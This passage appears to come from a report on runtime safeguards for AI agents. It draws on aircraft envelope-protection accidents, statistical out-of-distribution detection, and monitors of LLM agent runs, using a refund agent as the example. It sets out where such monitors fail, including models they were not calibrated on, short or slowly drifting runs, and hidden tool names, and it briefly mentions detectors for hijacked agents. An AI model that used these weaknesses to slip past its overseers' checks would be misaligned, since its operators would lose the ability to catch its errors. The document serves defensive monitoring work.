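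The control law also removed a physical cue. An Airbus does not tend to return to its trimmed speed, and this one had lost the protections that normally compensate. If thrust is too low, an A330 in this state can slow into a stall without anyone touching the stick. BEA thought this could have contributed to the co-pilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

### Mode confusion

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation, including the errors people make when they lose track of what it is doing. Mode confusion occurs when a person thinks a system is in one mode but it is in another, so an action has an effect they don't expect. For example, a pilot can hold the stick fully back in normal law without stalling the aircraft, but the same action in alternate law can cause a stall.

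Whether this happened on Air France 447 is uncertain. The co-pilot who was not flying read out the change to alternate law eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had the information. BEA thought the other co-pilot might not have fully understood what the change meant and might still have held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, but the recorders could not show what that co-pilot believed. A pilot with that belief might well dismiss a stall warning as false.

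The flight director, which draws two bars on the main display to show pilots how to steer, gives somewhat better evidence. The bars disappeared when the speed data failed and came back without any action by the crew, whereas someone would have had to press a button to restore the autopilot. Before the failure, the bars showed the crew how to hold altitude, but shortly before the long stall warning they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Nobody called out the change of mode, and BEA thought the co-pilot had probably tried to follow the bars.

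### XL Airways 888T

The displays on Air France 447 at least indicated that protection was gone. Six months earlier, on 27 November 2008, an A320 lost its stall protection while still in normal law. XL Airways Germany was returning the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, at the end of a lease, and the crew were checking its systems on a flight from Perpignan, France.

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft, probably without properly masking its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze during the flight. Their vanes stuck at 4.2° and 3.7°, both normal readings for cruise, and the crew did not notice.

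The crew then tested the stall protection. Airbus' manual requires crews to do this at 10,000 feet or higher, after reviewing the minimum speeds and deciding how they will stop the test if the system doesn't work. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* explains that the crew had shortened the flight because they could not carry out all the checks in general airspace. They started the test at about 4,000 feet without reviewing the limits. The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited for the protection to activate. The crew were relying on the system they were testing to keep them safe, but it did not activate because the frozen vanes still showed a safe angle.

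The protection would also have stopped the automatic trim. Without the protection, the trim moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. At 99 knots the third sensor, which still worked, set off the stall warning. One sensor was enough because the warning does not depend on a majority. On the A330, for example, it uses the highest valid reading. This makes false warnings more likely, but it also prevents two low readings from blocking a real one.

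The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. The aircraft rolled and pitched so violently that its airspeed readings diverged, and the computers changed to direct law, which has no automatic trim. The crew got a message to trim by hand, but the captain did not do so. With the stabiliser fully nose-up and the engines at full power, even full forward stick could not keep the nose down. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

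### The Lufthansa A321

On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack vanes froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. They stuck at about 4.5°, close to the XL Airways readings, but this time the frozen vanes turned the protection on.

The outcomes differed because the threshold at which the protection starts to act falls as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. The XL Airways crew were flying slowly, so the threshold was above the frozen readings even as the true angle of attack reached the stall. The A321 was gaining speed, and at Mach 0.675 its threshold had dropped to 4.2°, below the frozen reading of 4.5°.

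When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot because the speed display looked wrong, the protection lowered the nose. Lowering the nose normally reduces the measured angle until it reaches the threshold, but the reading was frozen, so the nose kept dropping. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet. To stay level, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back.

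Pulling back on the stick helped because it could still select an angle above the threshold, up to a maximum of 5.8° when the event began. That maximum also falls as the Mach number rises. If it had dropped below 4.5°, even pulling the stick fully back would have selected an angle lower than the frozen reading, and the nose would have kept falling. EASA (2014), the European regulator, warned of this worst case in an emergency directive for the A330 and A340.

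The computers rejected the third sensor, the only correct one, about a minute after the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook, so they exchanged messages with the airline's technicians. They first switched off the air data unit connected to the correct sensor, which changed nothing. After reviewing the readings, the technicians suggested that the vanes of the other two sensors might be frozen. The crew then switched off a second unit. This left the flight control computers with only one unit they accepted, so they changed to alternate law, which removed the protection. The crew no longer had to pull back constantly to fly level, and the autopilot worked again.

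The crew had flown against the protection for 55 minutes. The pilots regained proper control in alternate law, although the same law had exposed the Air France crew to a stall. The BFU's interim report did not establish why the vanes froze, and an examination of all three sensors at the manufacturer found no defect that would explain it.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, the computers of a Qantas A330 at 37,000 feet acted on false air data from one source, although the other two sources were correct. One unit had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, for all flight parameters, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt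 to the ceiling, FlightGlobal reported. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

A vote compares readings at one moment, but the computers also need a rule for a reading that jumps and then returns to normal. The rule on Qantas flight QF72 was generally very effective, but it failed when one unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, according to a passage of the ATSB report quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. ATSB also identified two flights on which a unit had malfunctioned in a similar way without upsetting the aircraft. QF72's pitch-down was the only one known to result from the design flaw in over 28 million flight hours, so ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reported that investigators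 never determined what had triggered the spikes.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a related case because it also lowered the nose in response to a high angle-of-attack reading, in its case by moving the horizontal stabiliser. Boeing added it mainly so that the control forces near a stall would meet certification rules. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated it repeatedly before the crashes of Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, which killed 346 people.

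MCAS was more limited than full envelope protection. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up and set no limits on angle of attack, bank, load factor or speed. The 737's conventional controls left pilots with final authority. They could pull against MCAS, trim the nose back up or switch off the electric trim, but they had to identify the fault quickly while the control forces grew. On the Ethiopian flight, the failed sensor also set off the stick-shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. FlightGlobal reported BEA's view that this alert had already put the crew under rapidly growing stress before they began struggling with MCAS, and that they had carried out only one of the actions the alert should have prompted.

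### What the makers and regulators changed

After Air France 447 crashed, EASA banned the aircraft's type of pitot probe from the A330 and A340, and allowed no more than one of the same maker's newer model on each aircraft. It also warned crews not to re-engage the autopilot until the airspeed readings had been plausible for 30 seconds, because of the risk of a sudden change in pitch.

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a "digital backup speed", which estimates airspeed without the pitot probes, mainly from angle of attack, load factor, weight and configuration. It is calculated like stall speed, but with the lift coefficient at the current angle of attack instead of the maximum. The estimate is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display puts a line through the last digit to show this limited precision. The autopilot can keep flying on the estimate if all three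 normal airspeeds fail. If the estimate fails too, the autopilot can still hold altitude and heading with the flaps and gear up. This makes it less likely that the autopilot will disconnect and hand control to surprised pilots, as it did on Air France 447. But the estimate depends on the angle-of-attack vanes, so it would presumably be wrong if they froze, as they did on an A321.

Airbus also added a red "STALL" message to the main display and a pitch limit in alternate law. BEA had recommended reviewing both the rule that silenced the stall warning at low measured speeds and the way the flight director bars return automatically.

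Other changes dealt with false angle-of-attack data. Airbus redesigned the filtering that had failed on Qantas 72. After the Lufthansa event, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if the protection activated wrongly, and EASA made this procedure mandatory. The FAA later replaced its own directive on the emergency procedure with one requiring operators to replace certain sensors and test the heating of others. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once for each high reading, and leave pilots enough control to counter the system.

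### Whether the accidents favour soft limits

Someone who prefers soft limits could point to the Lufthansa flight, whose pilots knew the aircraft should not be descending but could not simply overrule the protection. With a limit they could override with a firm pull, they could have flown normally at once. A 777 crew could also have used their guarded switch, whereas the A321 crew needed 55 minutes and outside help to find the right unit to switch off.

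The two stall accidents support different conclusions. Once Air France 447 was in alternate law, it had no hard limit on angle of attack, only a stall warning that the pilot could ignore. The pilot kept pulling back for 54 seconds while the warning correctly sounded. A 777's stronger control forces might have got the pilot's attention, but the aircraft needs valid data to produce them. According to Airways Magazine, Boeing's secondary mode, which takes over after certain failures, also loses most protections. On XL Airways 888T, a Boeing-style limit on trimming at low airspeed might have helped, because the aircraft's airspeed data were still good when its angle-of-attack data were not. That benefit would come from using a different sensor, which a hard limit could also do.

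When a protection system receives false data, it can do much more harm if it moves the controls itself than if it only resists the pilot. The pitch-down on Qantas 72 was over in less than two seconds, too quickly for an override to prevent the injuries. A system that only made the stick heavier would not have thrown people against the ceiling. Pilots could override MCAS, but it kept moving the stabiliser, and two crews lost control.

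Airbus responded to stalls in alternate law by adding another hard limit, this one on pitch. With the flaps and gear up, it stops the nose from rising above a maximum pitch that varies with altitude, even if the pilot keeps pulling back. The aircraft measures pitch with inertial sensors, which need no outside air, so blocked probes and frozen vanes don't affect the measurement. The limit also depends on the altitude reading, but on an A330 in conditions like those of Air France 447, a blocked pitot probe shifts that reading by at most about 350 feet.

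## Detecting unfamiliar states statistically

An aircraft's computers can compare the angle of attack with a maximum that engineers worked out in advance. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for a refund agent, but the shop has records of thousands of ordinary refunds. Software can learn from those records what a normal run looks like and raise an alert when a new run differs. The shop then doesn't have to list everything that might go wrong, though it still needs to know how often the alerts will be right.

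### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector computes a score s(x), which rises as x looks less like the reference data, and flags x as unfamiliar if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The input x could be a customer's message, a single tool result or the record of a whole run.

Suppose the score is how long the payment service takes to reply, and in testing it nearly always replied within two seconds. A two-second threshold would catch a badly overloaded service, and lowering it to one second would catch the overload earlier but also flag more ordinary replies. Researchers therefore report both a detection rate (the share of unfamiliar cases that the detector flags) and a false-alarm rate (the share of familiar cases that it flags). To compare scores without choosing a threshold, they often use the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one.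 The AUROC is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

### Three classic scores

The best-known scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs come from work on image classifiers. Given an input x, a classifier computes a number fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i. It then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It uses the maximum softmax probability:

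s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

The idea is that a classifier should be less sure of its answer when an image is unlike those it learned from. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probability a classifier assigns to its answer is misleading on its own, because networks often assign high probability to wrong answers. This probability can still be useful for ranking inputs.

Two years later, Kimin Lee and colleagues used the network's internal features instead, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). If z(x) is the list of features that the network computes for x, μ_c the average features of class c, and Σ their covariance matrix, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

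s(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the average in standard deviations, while allowing for features that vary together. Suppose a shop's order values and refund amounts have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is about 1.5. If the order value is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the refund is 1.5 below, the distance is about 6.7, although neither number is unusual by itself.

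Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, returned to the logits and proposed the energy score:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is a constant, often 1. The energy is low when at least one logit is large, which indicates strong evidence for some class. Softmax discards this information because it depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) both give a top probability of 99.95%, but their energies are about −10 and −5. In a standard image test, Liu and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The softmax score also accepted 51% of unfamiliar images on average, while the energy score accepted 33%.

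### Why better scores have not solved the problem

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods have a flaw that no better formula can fix. Softmax and energy scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known class to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the input's features are unusual. Neither approach measures whether the input comes from a different source. For example, a classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks need not learn what separates cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues tested such a classifier on dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of just 0.537. Across 14 larger image models, scores based on logits accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

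Another approach is to model how likely each input is under normal conditions and flag the unlikely ones. But an unlikely input isn't always a sign of trouble. If outages only make payment replies slower, an extremely fast reply is rare but harmless. By Bayes' rule, how strongly an input indicates an unfamiliar state depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar), and the shop has data only for the denominator.

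Language models can partly substitute for the numerator. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that compares a text's probability under a general pre-trained model, which represents text from any source, with its probability under a version fine-tuned on familiar data. This could help with odd messages from customers, but a general model of text is a poor guide to how the shop's payment service behaves when it breaks.

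### Conformal calibration

Whatever score the shop uses, it has to choose a threshold. Conformal calibration does this with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The shop takes n ordinary runs that it didn't use to build the score, computes their scores and sorts them. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, it sets the threshold at the kth lowest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 runs and an α of 5%, k is 190. A new ordinary run is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 in 200 chance of landing above the threshold. This works for any score, including a useless one, because it limits only false alarms and does not promise to detect anything.

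The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption is reasonable while conditions stay the same, but it fails if the shop calibrates in October and uses the threshold during the Christmas rush, or if it changes the model. A change can also hide problems. If the shop moves to a payment service that normally replies twice as fast, a serious slowdown may stay below the old threshold.

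Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, shows that a threshold can transfer poorly between models. Dubey's monitor scores each step of an agent's run and, much like conformal calibration, sets its threshold from the highest scores in healthy runs. After calibration on one small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs by another, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same tasks with the same tools, and its AUROC was 0.527. Recalibrating on Llama's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the monitor could work for either model but needed new data for each.

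Calibration also takes more data than a small team might expect. With n scores, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 ordinary runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) applied a conformal threshold to agents with an α of 20%, using about 21 successful runs for calibration. The researchers also used these runs to decide when to stop training the detector, which weakens the guarantee slightly because the runs were no longer completely new to the detector.

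### Unfamiliar and unsafe

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would only establish that a case is unfamiliar. The shop wants to know whether the agent will handle it badly, and an agent can fail on familiar cases and succeed on unfamiliar ones.

| | Agent acts acceptably | Agent acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Refunds a broken kettle as it did in testing | Pays the wrong amount on a routine refund, as it does one time in twenty |
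| **Unfamiliar** | Answers its first message in Welsh correctly | Pays twice because confirmations have stopped arriving |

A perfect OOD detector would flag both cases in the bottom row and neither in the top row, so it would delay the Welsh customer unnecessarily and let the wrong payment through.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured this gap for image classifiers. The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true labels, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch, using two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the images showed new kinds of object, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It was lower still when the researchers had altered familiar images, for instance by blurring them. The detector also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled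 correctly.

Guérin and colleagues also question whether "unfamiliar" has a clear meaning. When they brightened a set of images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Where to start calling the images out-of-distribution is a matter of choice. They therefore recommend judging monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. The detectors that were best at spotting unfamiliar images were not always the best at spotting errors.

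Their recommendation is easy to follow with labelled images, but harder for the shop, which would have to find out whether each refund was correct. One of their findings is easier to apply. A detector caught slightly more errors (77% instead of 75%) when they removed misclassified images from its reference data. The shop could likewise remove known wrong payments from its record of "normal" runs, so that the detector isn't trained to accept them.

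OOD detection can still be useful. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on a restricted set of data and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the data didn't cover. The classifiers often missed these failures. Adding an OOD detector raised the share they caught by more than switching to a classifier with 20 times as many parameters did. A classifier can only recognise dangers similar to those in its training data, so a signal that a case is unfamiliar adds information, even though it doesn't show that the case is dangerous.

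*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends using separate monitors for separate threats. It applies this to software that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera images. One monitor checks whether conditions are inside the operational design domain, another whether the image resembles the training data, and a third whether the model's internal state or output suggests an error. For the refund agent, the three monitors could check whether the order is from the UK, whether the run looks like earlier ones, and whether the proposed payment makes sense.

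### What a detector can learn from normal data

Could a detector learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar case, given enough normal data? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in general it could not. They define the error of a detector as

R = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out

where R_in is its error on familiar cases, R_out its error on unfamiliar ones, and α the weight on unfamiliar cases (a different α from the one in conformal calibration). OOD detection is learnable in a set of situations if some algorithm, trained only on familiar cases, approaches the lowest achievable error in all of them as its data grow.

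If a detector must handle every possible situation, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable for any detector that does more than give every input the same verdict. This is because normal and unfamiliar situations can look the same. For example, a payment reply might take three seconds on a busy ordinary day or at the start of an outage. The best rule is to accept the reply if outages are rare and flag it if they are common. The normal data contain no outages, so a detector can't learn from them which rule is better.

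Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection can remain unlearnable even if no input is both familiar and unfamiliar. This happens when the detector has limited complexity and can accept infinitely many different inputs. Roughly, a finite number of normal examples isn't enough to determine where the normal region ends, and unfamiliar cases might lie just beyond any of them.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions in which detection is learnable. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from standard neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The refund agent's five tools can each be up or down, which gives a finite number of combinations, so the shop can check the current one against those it has tested. Customers' messages and exact response times have too many possible values to list this way. The researchers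 conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

These are worst-case results, because a single guarantee has to cover every situation in the set. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition, in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. That is encouraging for a shop with a well-behaved payment service, but the shop can't tell in advance how many normal runs will be enough unless it knows which case it is in.

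### From single inputs to whole runs

An agent's run gives a detector much more to work with than a single image does. It also gives problems more places to hide.

| What the detector scores | What it could notice | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Loops, skipped steps, unexpected tools | An outage in which the agent makes its usual calls |
| Timing | A slow or stalled service | A database that serves last night's copy at normal speed |
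| Tool results | Errors, garbled data | A plausible order with two items missing |
| Internal activations | A model answering without the features it normally relies on | Everything, if the model's provider does not expose them |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether a landing model's activations contain the features it needs to estimate its position. The model can give a confident answer to a valid-looking image even when those features are missing. Dubey accepts that activations are a better signal than outside observations for anyone who has access to them. Companies that rent a model through an online service usually don't have that access.

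A sequence of steps can also be unusual even when each step looks normal. If the agent looks up an order, pays £40, looks up the order again and pays another £40, all four calls are ordinary, so a detector that scores them separately would not flag any of them.

Dubey's monitor handles sequences by predicting each step from the earlier ones and adding up small surprises. The running total, called a CUSUM, is

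Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

where zₜ measures how surprising step t is compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 2, and every step has a mild surprise of 0.8. No single step would set off the alarm, but the total grows by 0.3 each time and passes 2 at the seventh step.

The monitor needs time to build up this evidence. When at least nine steps remained after a failure began, it detected 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler detector without memory. When three or fewer remained, the advantage was 9 points. The refund agent handles a kettle refund in four tool calls, so it would often finish before much evidence had built up. None of the monitors of this type that Dubey tested detected a very gradual drift away from the goal.

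Dubey created most of the failures deliberately, and some resemble a tool outage. The monitor's detection rate for repeated tool errors ranged from 17% to 100% across collections of runs. It did worse when a tool returned the wrong document (at most 20%) or malformed data (5% to 50%), although a later version that also examined the content of tool results did considerably better. Removing the model's uncertainty about its own words, a measure related to the softmax score, from the monitor made no measurable difference.

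Fixed checks did better than the monitor on the failures they covered. Dubey wrote code that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results and confirmed that it made every required call. On one set of runs, these checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Many tasks can't be checked this way because, unlike refunds, they lack known steps or a total to recalculate.

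New tools can cause false alarms. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, hid tool names from detectors trained to spot agents under an attacker's control. At its chosen threshold, one detector flagged 19% of normal runs when all the names were visible and 66% when none were. A shop that replaced its payment service could see a similar rise in false alarms even if the new service worked perfectly.

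### TrajAD and Trajectory Guard

Two detectors are designed specifically for the steps of an agent's run. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters to read a run, decide whether it contains an anomaly and identify the first bad step. They took successful runs from 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and web browsing, altered one step in each run, and had a strong language model continue from there. The resulting dataset, TrajBench, has 63,484 runs, half normal and half anomalous. The anomalous runs are split evenly into three types: the agent fails the task, wastes steps, or carries on when it should stop.

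TrajAD had a precision (the share of alerts that were correct) of 82.9% and a recall (detection rate) of 82.5%. On a balanced test set, these figures imply that it flagged about one normal run in six. The same model without fine-tuning had a recall of 69.0%, and a model twice the size reached 69.6%. TrajAD correctly identified and described the bad step in 53.8% of cases, while no untuned model exceeded 10%.

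In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a much smaller and faster detector on 5,752 normal runs. The detector learns to match tasks with suitable sequences of steps, and to compress and reconstruct normal sequences. A run looks anomalous if its steps don't suit the task or if the detector reconstructs them poorly. To test the detector, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal runs, such as a search for new phone apps in the middle of changing a customer's phone plan.

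| Detector | Precision | Recall | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 94% | 91% | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as a judge | 93% | 98% | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 89% | 97% | 735 ms |
| Best standard detector | 86% | 57% | Not reported |

The standard detectors averaged all the steps of a run before scoring it, so unusual steps had less effect on the score. We estimate from the number of runs in the test that Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of normal runs. It did worse on runs of more than ten steps.

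Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections, where it detected 86% of runs from a security benchmark and 92% of failures in systems with several agents. It therefore responds to failures GPT-5 did not write. But the collections had no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the tests could not measure how many false alarms this one would raise in those settings.

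The anomalies in both datasets are mostly mistakes in the agent's own steps, whereas an outage changes the agent's surroundings. If payment confirmations stopped arriving but the refund agent took its usual steps, Trajectory Guard would give the run the same score as a normal one, because it reads only the task and the planned steps. It might flag the run if the agent started repeating its payment request, but by then the customer may have been paid twice.

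TrajAD reads tool results, and some runs in TrajBench partly resemble an outage. In these runs, Liu and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and made the agent continue with an invented plan. However, the normal half of the dataset consists of unaltered successful runs, so it apparently has no examples of an agent that loses a tool and correctly stops, which is the behaviour AgentAbstain rewards. A detector trained on this data could learn to treat the missing tool itself as the error and flag an agent that handles an outage well. A better test would switch off real services and include both good and bad responses.

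### What the alerts are worth

Test sets such as TrajBench are half anomalous, but a shop's ordinary traffic is not. If π is the share of runs that are unfamiliar, the precision of a detector is

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, and its detector catches 95% of unfamiliar runs and falsely flags 5% of familiar ones, slightly better than Trajectory Guard's rates. Only 10 runs are unfamiliar in a quiet month, but a long outage in another month affects 6,000.

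| | Quiet month | Month with an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar runs | 10 | 6,000 |
| Correct alerts | 9.5 | 5,700 |
| False alarms | 499.5 | 200 |
| Total alerts | 509 | 5,900 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1.9% | 96.6% |
| Unfamiliar runs missed | 0.5 | 300 |

The detector is equally good in both months, but its alerts are much less likely to be correct in the quiet month. For half of that month's alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Abbasi and colleagues found the same effect with real scores. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught.

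If the shop applied the 5% rate to each step instead of each run, 40% of normal ten-step runs would raise at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. Dubey avoids this by setting the threshold from the highest score in each healthy run.

In the quiet month, automatically freezing every flagged refund would delay about 500 ordinary customers to stop nine or ten unfamiliar runs, some of which the agent would have handled well. A milder response makes more sense. For example, the harness could check with the payment service whether it has already refunded that order. The check might take a second and would do little harm when the alert is false.

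Human review takes a lot of staff time in both months. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend 42 hours on the quiet month's alerts, and they might well miss the unusual refund after looking at dozens of ordinary ones in a row. The outage alerts would take 492 hours, and nearly all of them would be about one broken service, so staff need a single message about the outage instead of 5,900 separate cases.

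The shop can detect the outage by counting how many alerts arrive together. In normal conditions, about 5 in every 100 runs raise an alert. If the outage affects 60% of runs, that rises to about 59. A rule that suspends all payments after 20 alerts in 100 runs would react quickly to the outage, and would trigger by chance in fewer than one in a million batches if false alarms were independent. The suspension would also stop payments in later unfamiliar runs that the detector misses.

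False alarms are not always independent, though. When Dubey's monitor ran on a new model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs, which would trigger this rule immediately. A sudden rise in alerts is good evidence that something has changed, but the shop still has to find out what changed before deciding whether to stop payments to customers.

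## Checking current conditions against a list of tested ones

To find out what has changed, the shop could list the conditions in which it tested the refund agent, have the harness measure the same conditions while the agent works, and restrict the agent when they don't match. The harness could report, for example, that the order data are nine hours old and that nobody has tested the agent on data older than five minutes. This check needs no training data, but it catches only changes in conditions that someone thought to list.

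### What to measure

| Condition | How the harness can measure it | Example of a tested range |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and tool versions | Compare version numbers and hashes (short fingerprints of files) with those from the test | Exact match |
| Tool health | Send each tool a harmless request with a known answer | Correct answer within two seconds |
| Age and completeness of data | Read the time of the last update, and compare the item prices with what the customer paid | Under five minutes old, and the totals agree |
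| Remaining budget | Count the model calls left before each payment | Enough to pay, update the order and send the email |
| Permissions | Read what the agent's credentials actually allow | Same rights as in the test |
| Reviewer availability | Measure how long requests wait in the approval queue | Staff answer within 30 minutes |

*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) recommends a similar list for agents that help manage traffic, plus the resources needed for a fallback and the cases the agent must not handle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends checking at start-up that the policies, sandbox settings and logs have loaded correctly, then writing a signed record of the policy version, tool list and model settings. If errors or costs later pass a threshold, the deployment should automatically reduce the agent's autonomy.

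*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a formal version of such a check. If sᵢ is the state at step i of a run and aᵢ the agent's action, the run complies with its envelope only if, at every step,

aᵢ ∈ Π, domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ, φ(sᵢ) for all φ in Φ, and γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) for all γ in Γ

Π contains the permitted actions, and Σ contains the subjects the agent may reason about. Φ contains conditions that must always hold, such as "refunds on an order never exceed its price", and Γ contains regulatory rules about which actions are allowed in which states. The formula does not require the tools to be working, so the shop would have to add that requirement to Φ, for instance as "the order data are less than five minutes old".

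### The minimum equipment list

Airlines have used such lists for decades. An airliner normally has to match its certified design, with all the equipment that affects its airworthiness working. But some equipment isn't needed on every flight, such as a landing light in daylight, so an airline may fly with certain items broken if they appear on its minimum equipment list (MEL). The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how airlines write and use these lists. Each airline starts from a master list for the aircraft type and may make it stricter but not looser. Any item related to airworthiness that isn't on the list must work.

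The entry below comes from a draft revision of the FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List* for the Airbus A320 family. It applies when the heater on the captain's pitot probe is broken. The probe measures airspeed, and the heater keeps ice out of it.

| Part of the entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Number of heaters | Three installed, two required |
| Time limit | Repair within three days, not counting the day of discovery |
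| Other equipment | The air data units, heaters and failure warnings for the other two sets of probes must work, and maintenance staff must check them |
| Restrictions | No flight in visible moisture or in known or forecast icing, and no extended operations with diversion times beyond 120 minutes |

A broken heater matters little where there is no moisture to freeze, so the entry keeps the aircraft out of conditions where it would need the heater. The restrictions also depend on which heater has failed. If the first officer's heater has failed, the aircraft may still fly in icing conditions, but the crew may not take off in them with one particular flap setting while the related air data unit is off.

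Several of the FAA's rules would also suit an agent. An item counts as inoperative if it doesn't work consistently, so a crew can't treat a part with an intermittent fault as working. Some entries require mechanics to secure a broken part in a known position. For example, if both of the A320's wing anti-ice valves fail, mechanics may secure them closed, and the aircraft must then avoid icing. Conditions must also be specific. The FAA may not approve an entry that permits a broken item "provided procedures do not require its use", because the crew would still have to work out when procedures require it. Anyone who proposes a new item must state the next most critical failure, which is the one that would do the most harm once this item is broken.

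### Four rows for the refund agent

The shop could write a similar list for its own tools. The limits here are only illustrative.

| Tool out of service | Time limit | What must be true first | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | 1 day | The harness has switched off the payment tool and the retry queue, and the approval queue works | Look up orders and pass claims to staff, without promising a payment date |
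| Order database, running on last night's copy | 12 hours | The harness has locked lookups to that copy, and the payment service can list earlier refunds | Pay up to £40 if the payment service shows no earlier refund on the order |
| Email | 3 days | The order database works, and code saves every unsent message | Pay refunds as usual |
| Approval queue | 1 day | The harness holds every refund above £100 | Pay up to £100 and tell other customers that they must wait |

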